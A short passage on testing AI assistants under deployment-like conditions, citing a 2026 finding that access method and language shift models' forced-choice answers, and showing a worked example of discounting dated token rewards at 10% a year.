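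The trials should use the same instructions, user profile and software as the finished assistant. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that both the way researchers accessed a model and the language they used affected its answers to forced choices. Translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted how often the models chose each option by about 20 percentage points on average, and reversed each model's majority answer on two to six of the dilemmas.

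If a model fails the trials with dated rewards, the user can choose a discount rate and have ordinary software compare the rewards instead. At 10% a year, 27,000 tokens that arrive a month later are worth 26,786 at the earlier date, which is more than the 1,000 tokens offered then.
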